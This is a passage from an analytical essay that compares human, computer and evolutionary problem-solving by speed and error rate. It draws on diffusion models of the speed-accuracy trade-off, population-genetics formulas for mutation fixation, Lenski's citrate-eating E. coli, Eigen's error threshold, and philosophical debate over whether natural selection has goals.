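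Jensen's hypothesis may not hold for people. Tatel and colleagues think that time pressure may lead people to use different strategies on the matrices. A practised reader also does automatically what a beginner has to do deliberately. But people at least have the same general kind of brain, so they have more in common with each other than with a computer or natural selection. Natural selection doesn't take in a question, hold it in memory and look for the answer, so there is nothing for a reaction-time test to measure.

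McCarthy thought the situation for computers was the reverse of the one Jensen described, because they have plenty of speed and memory but lack some of the mechanisms. In his view, a program could do only what its designers understood well enough to build into it, and the computers of thirty years earlier would have been fast enough for intelligence if anyone had known how to program them. When a computer needed an enormous amount of computation to match a person, he took this as a sign that its designers had not understood how to do the task efficiently. Language models don't quite fit this description, because they learn many of their abilities from text without anyone having to understand how those abilities work. But they may still reach an answer differently from a person, which would make the difference in time hard to interpret.

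Suppose a computer adds up the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 one at a time, while a person uses the formula n(n + 1)/2. At a billion additions per second, the computer finishes in about a millionth of a second, long before the person works out that the answer is 500,500. If the numbers go up to a million billion instead, the computer needs more than eleven days, but the person can still write down the answer in a minute or two.

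## What errors show, and how they trade against speed

The number of errors people make on a test depends on what they can solve, how careful they are and whether they answer when unsure. Errors may therefore be no safer a basis for comparison than time, even though a wrong answer is wrong whether a person or a computer gives it.

### What an error count leaves out

Suppose three people each get 24 of the 36 questions right on Raven's matrices. The first runs out of time after answering 24 questions. The second answers every question and gets 12 wrong. The third gives up on the 12 hardest questions after a few seconds each and leaves them blank. They all have the same score, but only the second has made any errors. With more time, the first might have made 12 errors too, or none.

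Each puzzle has eight possible answers, so if the third person had guessed instead of leaving blanks, they would probably have gained one or two points and made ten or eleven errors. Guessing like this seems to be common. Sideridis and Alahmadi (2022), in *The Role of Response Times on the Measurement of Mental Ability*, found that among 869 students, very quick answers tended to go with low scores, probably because many were failed guesses. People may also guess or stop trying when little depends on the result, as *Data From a Validation Study of Two Psychometric Models on Test-taking Behavior* (2025) describes. Blanks are no easier to interpret, because time pressure can force people to skip questions, as Gonthier points out in *Potential Effects of Time Pressure on Intelligence Tests*.

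When people notice and correct a mistake, it adds to their time but not to their error count. In the block design task, someone who puts a block the wrong way round and then turns it still finishes with the right pattern, but a few seconds later.

Some test makers discourage guessing by deducting marks for wrong answers. With eight options, a deduction of one seventh of a mark makes a blind guess worth nothing on average. With true-or-false questions, the deduction must be a whole mark. Lajoie and Shore (1986), in *Intelligence*, marked a reading test this way, subtracting the number of wrong answers from the number of right ones. In the matrices example, the second person's score would fall from 24 to about 22 with the smaller deduction and to 12 with the larger one, while the other two would keep their scores of 24.

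### Speed, checking and persistence

In the 1950s W. D. Furneaux, a psychologist at the Institute of Psychiatry in London, tried to work out what goes into a test score. In *Intellectual Abilities and Problem-solving Behaviour*, he complained that psychologists had developed the ideas of speed, power and difficulty so haphazardly that they still disagreed about the definitions. His research led to a division of test performance into speed, error checking and persistence, and his colleague Hans Eysenck made this division part of a theory of intelligence. Roughly, a person with a hard problem searches for possible solutions, checks each one, and eventually gives up if none works. Two people who search equally fast can therefore get different scores, because one checks badly and hands in wrong answers while the other gives up early and leaves blanks.

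White (1973), in *Individual Differences in Speed, Accuracy and Persistence*, pointed out that the total score on an ordinary timed test mixes speed, accuracy and persistence, and also depends on which problems people choose to attempt. White proposed a mathematical model to describe the three separately. Eysenck (1973) published the model in *The Measurement of Intelligence*, alongside Furneaux's chapter.

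Eysenck's theory would give Kurzweil some support. According to Nettelbeck and Kirby's *Measures of Timed Performance and Intelligence* (1983), it implies that once we allow for accuracy and persistence, people differ in intelligence mainly because some basic mental process runs faster in some of them than in others. Nettelbeck and Kirby tested 182 adults on inspection time and reaction time, and concluded that such measures account for at most about 25% of the variation in IQ in the general population. This doesn't refute Eysenck, because these tasks might measure the basic process badly, but for his theory to hold, speed would have to explain much of the variation that they miss.

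Persistence may matter more than Eysenck expected. *The Role of Reinforcement Learning in Pragmatic Reasoning Tasks* (2026) cites a study by Cheyette and Piantadosi in which persistence, estimated from response times, explained 42% of the variation in people's performance on reasoning puzzles. A separate factor for ability then explained as little as 3%. But the 3% may understate how much ability matters, because people have more reason to continue with a problem when they are making progress, so good solvers may persist because of their ability.

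Lajoie and Shore compared speed and accuracy as predictors of IQ in 52 teenagers whose average IQ was 120. Measures of speed predicted IQ, but they added nothing significant once the researchers had taken accuracy into account. This is only weak evidence in favour of accuracy, because the study used 25 measures for 52 students, and 25 sets of random numbers would appear to explain about half the variation in IQ in a group that small.

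### How a solver trades accuracy for time

Even perfect records of speed and errors would still be hard to compare, because the same person can choose to be faster and less accurate. Psychologists call this the speed–accuracy trade-off. Heitz (2014), in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, reviews research that has found it in insects, rodents and primates.

An experiment with 32 rats shows why slower decisions can be more accurate. In *Regulation of the decision threshold by the locus coeruleus* (2026), the rats watched lights flash on their left and right, then poked their noses into a hole on one side to get a reward. Each flash had a 75% chance of being on the rewarded side. The rats could respond whenever they liked, and over more than 514,000 trials most of them did better when they waited longer. A rat that went by a single flash would be right 75% of the time, but one that followed the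 majority of three flashes would be right 84% of the time, and with five flashes 90%.

The psychologist Roger Ratcliff's diffusion model applies the same idea to any quick decision between two options. The solver gathers evidence, some of it misleading, until there is enough in favour of one option. *Decomposing the effects of context valence and feedback information* gives the standard equation, which amounts to:

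dx = v dt + dW

Here x is the evidence so far, which starts halfway between two boundaries at 0 and a. It drifts towards the correct boundary, a, at an average rate of v, while random noise, dW, pushes it up and down. The noise has a standard deviation of 1 over one second. The solver answers when x reaches either boundary, and the answer is wrong if that boundary is 0.

The drift rate v shows how quickly the solver takes in useful evidence, relative to the noise. The distance between the boundaries, a, shows how cautious the solver is, since a larger distance means waiting for more evidence. Two formulas follow from the equation:

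Error rate = 1 / (1 + e^(av))

Mean decision time = (a / 2v) × tanh(av / 2)

Tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as the number in brackets grows. With v = 1 and a = 1, the solver is wrong 26.9% of the time and takes 0.23 seconds on average. If it doubles a to 2, it is wrong 11.9% of the time but takes 0.76 seconds on average. Only the solver's caution, a, has changed, while its ability to take in evidence, v, is the same.

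A second solver with v = 2 and a = 0.5 also has an error rate of 26.9%, and answers in 0.06 seconds. An examiner who counted only errors would rank it below the cautious version of the first solver, although it takes in evidence twice as fast. For this reason, *Quantifying the benefits of using decision models* warns against treating either speed or accuracy as a direct measure of ability.

### The price of an error

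The obvious remedy is to combine the two into one score. The oldest way of doing this in psychology is to divide the average time for a correct answer by the proportion of answers that are correct, so that a lower score is better. *On the Utility of Integrated Speed-Accuracy Measures when Speed-Accuracy Trade-off is Present* traces this score to Townsend and Ashby, and gives the example of someone who takes 900 milliseconds and is right 90% of the time, for a score of 1,000. Another way is to add a fixed penalty for each error, say ten seconds. The two methods disagree about which setting of the first solver is better:

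| Setting (v = 1) | Errors | Time | Time divided by accuracy | Time plus 10 seconds per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hasty (a = 1) | 26.9% | 0.23 s | 0.32 | 2.92 |
| Cautious (a = 2) | 11.9% | 0.76 s | 0.86 | 1.95 |

With a fixed penalty for each error, the hasty setting scores better than the cautious one if the penalty is below about 3.5 seconds, and worse if it is above that. We can't determine the right penalty from the solver itself.

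Dividing time by accuracy is still a choice about how to weigh errors against speed. In this model, it gives the average time spent per correct answer, so the only penalty for a wrong answer is the time it took. That is about right for a thief trying every combination on a safe, which stays shut after a wrong one, but not for a thief guessing the PIN of a stolen bank card, who typically has only three attempts.

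The score also rewards guessing. Suppose pressing a button to answer adds 0.3 seconds to each response. The hasty setting then scores 0.73 and the cautious one 1.21. A solver that ignores the evidence and presses a button at random is right half the time and scores 0.6, which is better than either.

*Further Tests of the Utility of Integrated Speed-Accuracy Measures in Task Switching* describes the score as seemingly arbitrary, because there is no way of knowing whether speed and accuracy influence it equally. They evidently did not in the experiments that *A Systematic Investigation of Accuracy and Response Time Based Measures* analysed, where the score mostly reflected response time. The researchers tried expressing each person's time and accuracy as standard deviations from the group's average, and then averaging the two. This gives them equal weight, but how much an error counts then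 depends on who else takes the test, just as an IQ score depends on the norm group. If the group's times have a standard deviation of 0.2 seconds and its accuracy one of 5 percentage points, an error counts as much as 4 extra seconds, and the cautious setting scores better. In a group whose accuracy varies twice as much, an error counts as much as 2 extra seconds, and the hasty setting scores better.

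Experimenters can explicitly set a time penalty for errors. In *Optimal or not; depends on the task*, participants had to wait 0.8 seconds after every answer and an extra 1.8 seconds after each error. If we ignore the time it takes to press a button, the cautious setting would give 29.8 correct answers a minute under these rules and the hasty one 29.0. Without the extra wait, the cautious setting would give 33.8 and the hasty one 42.5.

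Given the delays, we can work out how cautious a solver should be. *Strategically managing learning during perceptual decision making* gives a formula for the combinations of time and errors that earn the most reward. For a solver with v = 1, the best value of a is about 1.5 with the 1.8-second wait and about 0.7 without it. How cautious a solver should be also depends on how good the evidence is. *Speed accuracy trade-off under response deadlines* explains that a solver needs little time if the evidence is very clear, and has no reason to wait if there is none. Taking longer is worthwhile when the evidence is somewhere in between.

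However, people don't necessarily weigh errors against time as the experimenter does. *A plastic corticostriatal circuit model of adaptation in perceptual decision making* uses a penalty of 2.5 seconds per error but notes that both people and animals may prefer speed or accuracy to the greatest possible reward. Someone who hates making mistakes may earn less reward than an equally able person who minds them less, even when both understand the rules.

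We can sometimes rank two solvers without deciding how to weigh errors against time. Lajoie and Shore describe an older method that sorts people into four groups by whether they are fast or slow, and accurate or inaccurate, on a picture-matching task. The fast, accurate people did better than the slow, inaccurate ones on both measures, so their ranking doesn't depend on the weighting. But to compare the slow, accurate people with the fast, inaccurate ones, we need to know how many seconds an error is worth.

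On a test for people, the test maker decides how to weigh errors against speed by setting the time limit and the marking rules. The decision may be arbitrary, but it is the same for everyone who takes the test. Nobody has set a common weighting for people and evolution, and it is hard to see how anyone could do so without choosing the result. A wrong answer loses a person a mark, while a harmful mutation may kill the organism that carries it and make almost no difference to the species. We also can't avoid the problem by showing that people are both faster and more accurate, because evolution has no single error rate to compare with theirs.

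### Estimating ability separately from caution

Someone who wants to keep speed and errors as a measure could reply that we don't need a price, because we can use both to estimate v. If E is the error rate and T is the mean decision time, the two formulas above give:

v = √[ ln((1 − E) / E) × (1 − 2E) / (2T) ]

Both settings of the first solver give v = 1, and the second solver gives v = 2, as they should. This works better than dividing by time or counting errors. *Cognitive Models in Intelligence Research* recommends the approach for studying intelligence, where v is how fast a person takes in information and a is how cautious they are.

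The method can also correct a mistaken conclusion about ability. Older adults are slower than young adults on many tasks, and researchers used to attribute this to a general slowing of thought. According to *A Diffusion Model Analysis of Magnitude Comparison in Children*, Ratcliff and colleagues found that slower movements and greater caution explained the difference better in one such comparison. The method isn't limited to two options, as *An Overview of Models for Response Times and Processes in Cognitive Tests* describes a version for multiple-choice questions.

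Estimating v takes many trials. After 100 trials, the measured error rate of the hasty solver would typically be about 4 percentage points too high or too low, which changes the estimate of v by about 20%. Reducing the error in v to 2% would take about 10,000 trials. The solver also has to make some mistakes, because the formula gives no finite answer when E is zero. In Nettelbeck and Kirby's reaction-time tasks, people did 64 trials at each level of difficulty and made errors on fewer than 0.5% of them, so most people would have made none.

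The simple formula also assumes that every trial is equally hard and that v stays the same throughout. A matrices question doesn't fit these assumptions, since a person may make no progress for two minutes and then suddenly see the rule. Even in simple tasks, hurrying may change more than how cautious people are. *Qualitative speed-accuracy tradeoff effects that cannot be explained by the diffusion model* describes results that the model can't account for if only the distance between the boundaries changes. If v also changes when people hurry, we can't treat it as a fixed ability.

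v depends on the task as well as the solver, which is the most serious problem for comparing different kinds of solver. If each flash had a 90% chance of being on the correct side instead of 75%, the same rat would have a higher v. We could compare two rats on the same flashes, and perhaps a rat and a person. But we can't use a rat's v for flashes to judge whether it is more intelligent than a person who has a lower v for some other task. To measure v for evolution, we would first have to find a decision that it makes thousands of times under the same conditions, and know which answer is right.

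## How fast evolution works and how often it errs

The fate of each new mutation is the closest thing evolution has to a repeated decision. The mutation either disappears or eventually spreads to every member of the population, which biologists call fixation. Population genetics, the mathematical study of how gene variants become more or less common, has formulas for how long fixation takes and how likely it is. We can use these formulas to quantify Kurzweil's "ponderous pace".

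### How long a useful mutation takes to spread

Both formulas use the selection advantage, s, which is the proportion by which carriers of a variant out-reproduce the others. If carriers have 3% more offspring, s is 0.03, and the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by about 3% each generation. In a population of N individuals, a new mutation starts with one carrier, so the ratio is about 1 to N. When only one non-carrier remains, it is about N to 1. The ratio therefore has to grow by a factor of N², and the number of generations this takes, T, follows from the rule for compound growth:

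e^(sT) = N²

T = 2 ln(N) / s

In *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, the American writer on artificial intelligence Eliezer Yudkowsky calculates how long a beneficial mutation takes to spread through a population. A mutation with a 3% advantage takes about 768 generations in a population of 100,000. With a 1% advantage and a population of a million, it takes 2,763 generations, which would be about 69,000 years for humans at 25 years per generation.

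Population size affects how long a mutation takes to spread much less than the mutation's advantage does. Raising the population in the first case from 100,000 to 500,000 adds only 107 generations, but cutting the advantage from 3% to 1% triples the time. Mutations spread slowly because they can only become more common when their carriers have offspring. Yudkowsky compares this to Henry Ford having to build one car, sell it, buy the parts for 1.01 cars, and repeat this until he reached a million, without a bank or investor.

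Most useful mutations never get that far. A 3% advantage is only an average, and the first carrier may die young or have no offspring for unrelated reasons. Suppose the number of offspring who inherit the mutation varies randomly (following a Poisson distribution) around an average of 1 + s. If p is the chance that a new mutation survives, it dies out only if the line of every one of those offspring dies out, so:

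1 − p = e^(−(1 + s)p)

When a mutation's advantage s is small, its chance of fixation p is close to 2s, a result that Yudkowsky takes from a 1927 paper by the British biologist J. B. S. Haldane. For example, a mutation with a 3% advantage has about a 6% chance of fixation.

If the mutation is lost, the population has to wait for it to happen again. In a population of a million, with one copying error per 100 million bases per generation, Yudkowsky puts the wait at about a hundred generations. If the mutation has a 6% chance of succeeding each time it occurs, it would have to occur about 17 times on average before it succeeded, which would take roughly 1,700 generations. It would then need about 920 generations to spread, so the wait would take up most of the total time.

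A larger population shortens the wait for a mutation because more mutations occur in parallel. With 100 million individuals, the same mutation would appear about once a generation. But it would take slightly longer to spread through the larger population.

Complex features take longer still, because some mutations are useful only in combination with others. In Yudkowsky's example, mutation B gives a 5% advantage only to individuals that also have mutation A. While 1% of the population has A, B's average advantage is 0.05% and its chance of fixation is 0.1%. Once everyone has A, that chance rises to 10%. He therefore expects the parts of a complex feature to evolve one after another, at about a thousand generations each, and the whole feature to take several million years. The steps can overlap more than this suggests, though, because half the population has A midway through its spread, which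 already gives B an average advantage of 2.5%.

### How much information selection adds

Useful mutations that don't depend on each other can spread at the same time, but this works better in species that reproduce sexually. If two such mutations arise in different bacteria that reproduce only by dividing, their descendants compete, and one line may die out along with its mutation. Sexual reproduction mixes the parents' DNA, which geneticists call recombination, so one individual can inherit both mutations. Researchers have tried to express the rate of evolution, with and without recombination, in bits. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options.

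The Japanese geneticist Motoo Kimura made an early estimate of evolution's speed in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961). He measured genetic information by how unlikely it would be to arise by chance, and estimated that about 100 million bits had accumulated since the Cambrian period began, which he put at 500 million years ago. The total is 12.5 megabytes, accumulated at an average of one bit every five years.

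*How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (2025) criticises earlier measures, including Kimura's. One problem is that the measured gain grows without limit the rarer the successful variant was at the start. A variant that began in one individual in a million would count for about 20 bits, but if selection only determined which of two variants the population ended up with, it can't have produced more than one bit.

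Robert Worden, a researcher at University College London, proposed a speed limit in 1995 and defended it in *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (2022). He measures information in the bodies and behaviour of a species instead of in its DNA. If half of a species has blue eyes and half has brown, and selection then leaves only blue, the species has gained one bit. When each pair of parents has K offspring on average, his limit on the long-term gain is about:

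log₂(K / 2) bits per generation

If each pair has four offspring, two must die or fail to reproduce for the population to stay the same size. Selection can then eliminate at most half the possibilities, which is one bit of information. With 16 offspring, the limit is three bits. *No Speed Limit For Evolution*, a critical essay, points out that some organisms are under enormous selection pressure. A fish that lays two million eggs would have a limit of about 20 bits, although most of its eggs are presumably lost to bad luck, which adds no information.

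The British physicist David MacKay reached a very different result in a 1999 paper and a 2003 textbook. In his model, a genome has G positions, each either good or bad, and an individual's fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles every generation, and only the fitter half breeds. If G is 10,000 and the genomes start random, individuals have 5,000 good positions on average, with a standard deviation of 50. Removing the less fit half raises the average by about 40.

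Without recombination, the descendants of the best genomes soon take over, and further progress has to wait for new mutations. The population gains at most about one bit per generation. Recombination mixes the parents' genomes in their offspring, which restores much of the variation, so selection can make a similar gain again. MacKay found that with recombination the gain is of the order of √G bits per generation, where G is the size of the genome in bits. Worden takes the human genome to be 100 million bits, so MacKay's rate would be up to 10,000 bits per generation. *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011) describes the same contrast between sexual and asexual populations.

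Worden rejects MacKay's model because it simply adds up the effects of the genes. Many chemical processes in a cell depend on a chain of reactions, and if one enzyme in the chain doesn't work, the others are useless. He makes the same point about eyes and brains, whose parts all have to fit together. This is a good objection to using MacKay's rate for the evolution of an eye, but Worden goes too far when he calls the model irrelevant to every living species. Many genes influence a trait such as height, and their small effects roughly add up.

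Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, derived a more general limit. They define information by how far selection shifts the probabilities of different outcomes from what they would be without it. The most a population can gain in a generation is proportional to its size multiplied by a measure of how much its members differ in fitness. This limit can exceed those of Kimura and Worden by a factor as large as the population size if selection on each gene is weak. Strong selection is less efficient because much of it only makes a variant spread faster, without adding to the final result.

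For a population of 10,000 with modest differences in fitness, their formula allows 600 bits per generation. At that rate, selection could determine 10% of the human genome in a million generations, although they doubt that this happened. The estimates for a species like ours therefore range from about one bit per generation to thousands, depending on the model and what counts as information. Even with an agreed figure, we could not say whether people are faster, because nobody has worked out how many bits an inventor adds in a day under any of these definitions.

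### One experiment on four clocks

The biologist Richard Lenski began an experiment in the late 1980s with 12 populations of *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium. Every day, someone in the laboratory moves a sample of each population to a fresh flask. According to the review *Microbial Experimental Evolution*, the populations were still adapting at 61,500 generations, long after biologists might once have expected them to stop, and had passed 68,000 generations after about three decades.

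The flasks also contain citrate, which the bacteria could not use as food at first. After 15 years, cells in one population evolved the ability to use it, and their descendants came to dominate that population. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, report that after 30 years it was still the only one of the twelve populations to have evolved this ability.

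Whether this was slow depends on what we count:

| Clock | Cost for the successful population | The same amount in human terms |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | 15 years | A long research project |
| Generations | About 33,000 | About 820,000 years |
| Organisms | About 2.7 trillion cells | More than 20 times the number of people who have ever lived |
| Energy | About 21,000 joules | What one person's brain uses in 18 minutes |

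The number of generations comes from the average pace of the whole experiment. The last two rows assume that a population produces about 500 million new cells a day from a quarter of a milligram of sugar, and that a human brain runs on 20 watts. These rows leave out the laboratory's electricity, which must have far exceeded the energy in the sugar.

People would probably beat evolution in calendar time, since a geneticist who already knew which DNA to change could perhaps make a citrate-eating bacterium in a few weeks. They would win by even more on the number of designs tested, because evolution needed trillions of attempts if every cell counts as one, although most cells were exact copies of their parents and so tested nothing new. But the bacteria used little energy. All twelve populations together used only about as much in 15 years as one person's brain uses in three and a half hours.

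The figure of 15 years also makes evolution look fast, because it describes only the population that succeeded. The other eleven had each gone 30 years without success, so the experiment produced one success in about 345 years of evolution, counting each population separately. The 15-year figure is right if we treat all twelve populations as a single search. Hundreds of years is a better guess for how long one population would typically need, though a single success is very little evidence.

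### When the clock starts

An inventor who designs something in an afternoon uses a brain that evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce, mostly long before there were people. Worden argues that the human brain contains very little new design compared with the brains of earlier mammals. He expects the brain to gain less than one bit per generation. Its great expansion in our ancestors took about 2 million years, or 80,000 generations of 25 years, so it would have gained less than 80,000 bits (10 kilobytes) in that time. MacKay's model would allow far more, but the basic plan of the brain would still be inherited from earlier mammals.

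If we measure from the origin of life, every human invention took about four billion years, and so did the evolution of citrate-eating bacteria. People and evolution then have almost exactly the same speed, and the measure no longer distinguishes work that took an afternoon from work that took a lifetime.

If we count only the time spent on the particular problem, the inventor needed an afternoon and the bacteria 15 years. This seems closer to how we judge people, since we don't include the evolution of the brain in a student's exam time. But students all inherit much the same kind of brain, so leaving out its evolution favours none of them, whereas here it favours the inventor over natural selection, which has no brain. Natural selection also benefited from earlier evolution, though, because the citrate experiment started with a working bacterium.

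We could instead add a share of the time the brain took to evolve to each inventor's own time. If we divided 500 million years equally among the roughly 117 billion people who have ever lived, each share would be about a day and a half. But dividing it equally is arbitrary, and so is leaving out all the animals that used their brains along the way. This is part of the wider problem of how to allow for built-in knowledge when comparing different kinds of solver.

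### What counts as a mistake

Evolution's error rate is at least as hard to define as its speed. Its most literal errors are mistakes in copying DNA. Porubsky, Dashnow and colleagues (2025), in *Human de novo mutation rates from a four-generation pedigree reference*, compared the DNA of parents and children in a family of 28 people and found 1.17 × 10⁻⁸ new single-letter changes per base per generation, or about one per 85 million bases. *Large, three-generation human families reveal post-zygotic mosaicism*, which covers 33 families, gives almost the same rate, 1.10 × 10⁻⁸. Both rates are more than ten times the one in a billion that Kurzweil gave for the copying machinery, partly because cells copy their DNA many times between generations.

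A human genome has so many letters that practically every child still inherits many copying errors. *Long-read sequencing of families reveals increased germline and postzygotic mutation rates* (Noyes, Sui and colleagues, 2026) found an average of 95 new mutations per child in 73 children. Porubsky and colleagues estimate 98 to 206, which is higher because they also counted changes in hard-to-read stretches of repeated DNA. So the copying is more than 99.999998% accurate per letter.

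Most of these mutations make no noticeable difference, so we might count only the harmful ones, or the deaths they cause. Counting deaths would give mild and severe mutations the same weight, because each harmful mutation in a stable population leads to about one death on average, as Yudkowsky explains in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*. A mutation that kills most of its carriers disappears quickly, while one that adds only 0.01% to the risk of dying may spread to about 10,000 individuals before it kills one of them.

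Deaths are also a poor measure of error because many have nothing to do with an organism's genes. If each pair of parents has 16 offspring and the population stays the same size, 14 of the 16 leave no offspring of their own. That would be a failure rate of 88%, even if the offspring were genetically identical and the survivors were just lucky. A death that does remove a harmful mutation is part of how natural selection corrects errors.

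A poor design differs from a copying error because accurate copying can preserve it from one generation to the next. In the human eye, for example, the nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave through a hole in the retina, which gives each eye a blind spot.

The loss of a useful mutation may be evolution's closest match to a wrong answer on a test. A mutation with a 3% advantage is lost 94% of the time. But a mutation with no effect has only a 1/N chance of spreading through a population of size N, as Hledík and colleagues note. In a population of 100,000, the useful mutation is therefore about 6,000 times more likely to spread than one with no effect, even though it is usually lost.

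### Why the best mutation rate is not zero

Making no mistakes earns a person full marks on a test, but a species that copied its genes without mistakes would eventually stop adapting. Selection could continue for a while on existing variation, as in Worden's example of blue and brown eyes, which needs no new mutations. But once everyone has blue eyes, there is nothing left to select. *Information geometry 16* states the connection between variation and adaptation mathematically. The square of the rate at which a population gains information equals the variance of its fitness, so the rate is zero if all its members are equally fit.

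Too many mutations, on the other hand, destroy what selection has already achieved. The German chemist Manfred Eigen described this danger in 1971, and biologists call the point at which it takes over the error threshold. Suppose a sequence has L letters that matter, and copying gets each letter wrong with probability μ. The chance of a perfect copy is (1 − μ)^L, or about e^(−μL). If the best sequence leaves σ times as many copies as its mutants do, it survives in the long run only if enough of those copies are perfect:

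σ × e^(−μL) > 1

μ < ln(σ) / L

A sequence of 10,000 letters can leave twice as many copies as its mutants and still be lost if copying errors are too frequent. With an error rate of 0.00005 per letter, about 61% of its copies are perfect. Twice 0.61 is more than 1, so the sequence survives. At 0.0001, only 37% are perfect. Twice 0.37 is less than 1, so the sequence gradually disappears among its mutants.

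Evolution has a trade-off like the one between speed and accuracy in people. Doubling the mutation rate halves the wait for a particular useful mutation but also damages more of what already works. People would avoid mistakes if doing so took no extra time, but evolution's errors are the source of anything new, so removing them would not make it faster and more accurate. We therefore can't score evolution by subtracting its errors from its achievements, as an examiner subtracts wrong answers from right ones.

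Harvard University's *Speed limit found on rate of evolution* (2007) gives another estimate of the highest tolerable mutation rate. Eugene Shakhnovich and his colleagues modelled the stability of the proteins that an organism needs to survive, and found a strong risk of extinction above about six mutations per genome per generation. People have far more than six, but only 1–2% of human DNA codes for proteins, so a child with 95 new mutations would typically have one or two in the protein-coding parts.

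With σ = 2 and the human error rate, Eigen's formula implies that natural selection could preserve about 59 million letters, or 2% of the human genome. But the formula assumes no recombination. According to Hledík and colleagues, sexual populations can maintain much more than the early theories allowed, especially if selection acts weakly on many genes at once. It is still an open problem how much more they can maintain.

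Yudkowsky ran into the same difficulty when he tried to calculate how much useful information human DNA can hold. He assumed that selection in mammals provides about one bit per generation and that every useful letter needs an equal share of it to stay intact. With one error per 100 million letters, this gave a maximum of 100 million useful letters, or 25 megabytes. His simulation of a sexual population didn't match this result, so he added a warning to the essay and advised readers not to cite the calculation. *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)* points out that the failure leaves open whether the true amount is above 25 megabytes.

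### Whether evolution is stupid

Yudkowsky concludes from the fixation formulas that natural selection is simple enough for us to "calculate exactly how stupid" it is. A human programmer can design a mechanism with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. People can plan a part before the parts it will work with exist, change several things at once, and learn from a single test. They can also copy each other's inventions, whereas foxes can't copy a new venom that evolves in snakes. Yudkowsky recalls the biologist Cynthia Kenyon saying that a graduate student can achieve in an hour what evolution could not in a billion years.

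He gives evolution some credit, noting that nobody can build a machine the size of a butterfly that reproduces itself. But he thinks human technology is already ahead in many other areas and that its lead is growing.

The formulas are sound as approximations, and they show that a single mutation spreads slowly. They are much less informative about the total output of evolution, since a sexual population can spread many mutations at once. Bacteria can also pick up useful genes from other species, so the point about foxes and snakes doesn't apply to all of life.

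The comparison with people is also less exact than it sounds. Yudkowsky writes that human intelligence is too complicated to calculate its efficiency. He therefore has figures only for evolution, and his ranking rests on examples such as the programmer's afternoon. People chose that task because they are good at it, and the example leaves out the time it took to develop the programmer's brain and educate the programmer.

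Yudkowsky ends by ridiculing a planner who makes random changes and waits through 768 rounds of testing for a 3% improvement. That would be absurd for someone planning a career or a military campaign, but it may be reasonable when each round takes very little time and energy and nobody knows how to design the improvement directly. Lenski's bacteria get through 768 generations in about four months, on the energy in a few crumbs of sugar.

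## Whether evolution has problems to solve

Speed and error scores both require a problem, an attempt to solve it and a standard of success. A person taking an IQ test has all three, but it is much less clear that natural selection does. Kurzweil counted the eye among evolution's achievements, but nobody gave natural selection the task of building one. Oak trees and mushrooms have no eyes, but that doesn't mean they failed at something. Some cave fish are descended from fish that could see, but they have lost their eyes, which take energy to grow and are useless in the dark. That loss is progress if the task was to survive in a cave, but a step backwards if it was to build an eye.

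### Whose problem it is

One answer is that evolution has no problems to solve, and we only talk as if it did. Veit (2021) points out in *Samir Okasha's Philosophy* that people describe "mother nature" as choosing the best traits and discarding the worst. But natural selection has no goal, unlike an engineer who designs a camera with some idea of the pictures it should take. A mutation in a light-sensitive cell tends to spread if its carriers leave more offspring now, whether or not it would later be useful in an eye.

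The philosopher Samir Okasha discusses this way of talking in his 2018 book *Agents and Goals in Evolution*. According to Wilson's review of the book, Okasha thinks biologists are often justified in describing organisms as if they had goals. A cactus doesn't think, but we can understand its spines as protection from animals that would eat it. Okasha thinks, however, that describing natural selection itself as an agent often goes too far and leads to confusion. *Concepts of agency in biology*, a summary of a later paper by Okasha, notes that biologists who talk of agents don't usually mean the evolutionary process.

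Okasha allows us to treat an organism as an agent because its traits mostly serve one purpose, its own fitness (roughly, its success in leaving offspring). But in some flowering plants, genes in the mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, stop the plant from making working pollen. Plants generally pass on mitochondria through their seeds and not their pollen, so the failure of the pollen doesn't hinder the passing on of these genes, but it does hinder that of the plant's other genes. Wilson replies that people have conflicting motives too, and we still regard them as agents, so unity of purpose must be a matter of degree. But evolution as a whole has much less of it than a plant. Natural selection made both cheetahs and gazelles fast, and the speed of each makes the other's speed less useful.

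Okasha concludes that no theory justifies the general claim that natural selection always increases fitness, and a simple example shows how selection can reduce it. Suppose short plants leave 1 + 2p offspring on average, where p is the share of the population that is short, and tall plants leave 0.5 more because they get more light. Tall plants therefore take over, and the average number of offspring falls from 3 when all the plants are short to 1.5 when all are tall.

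If evolution has no problems to solve, we can't score its speed or error rate. Organisms can still have problems. An eagle needs to find prey, for example, and we can ask how well its eyes help. But then the relevant time is the eagle's, not evolution's. The eagle may need a second to spot a rabbit, and its eyes grew in a few weeks inside an egg.

Talking about goals can still be useful. Gardner (2019), replying to Okasha, points out that some logical puzzles stump most people in one form but are easy when they are about agents with goals. Biologists who think of organisms as agents may therefore notice patterns they would miss in a table of gene frequencies. This is a good reason to keep the metaphor, but it doesn't give us a way to judge what evolution gets right or wrong.

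### Scoring evolution by its effects

Perhaps it doesn't matter that natural selection has no goals. A pocket calculator has none either, and we can still mark its answers right or wrong. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett defended a similar view. In *Darwin's "strange inversion of reasoning"* (2009), he quotes a critic who complained in 1868 that, on Darwin's theory, to make a perfect machine "it is not requisite to know how to make it". Dennett thought Darwin had discovered exactly this, and that Alan Turing had made a similar discovery about computers, which can do arithmetic without knowing what arithmetic is.

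Dennett called this "competence without comprehension". In a 2017 book quoted in the Christian Research Institute's *Dennett's Project*, he described natural selection as "an automatic reason-finder". Birds build nests to protect their young, and eyes are for seeing. These are real reasons even if neither the animals nor natural selection ever had them in mind.

We can measure how much detail an eye distinguishes and how much light it needs, whatever produced the eye. We can therefore score evolution without assuming that it has a mind. We choose a standard, such as an image of a certain sharpness, and ask how long evolution took to reach it and how rarely a random arrangement of cells would do as well.

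The score depends on the standard we choose, though. A cheap calculator does arithmetic faster than anything evolution has directly produced, but engineers have built no machine that can live on grass and reproduce as a rabbit does. We can measure how well each goal was met, but we still have to decide how much each should count.

### Choosing the target after seeing the result

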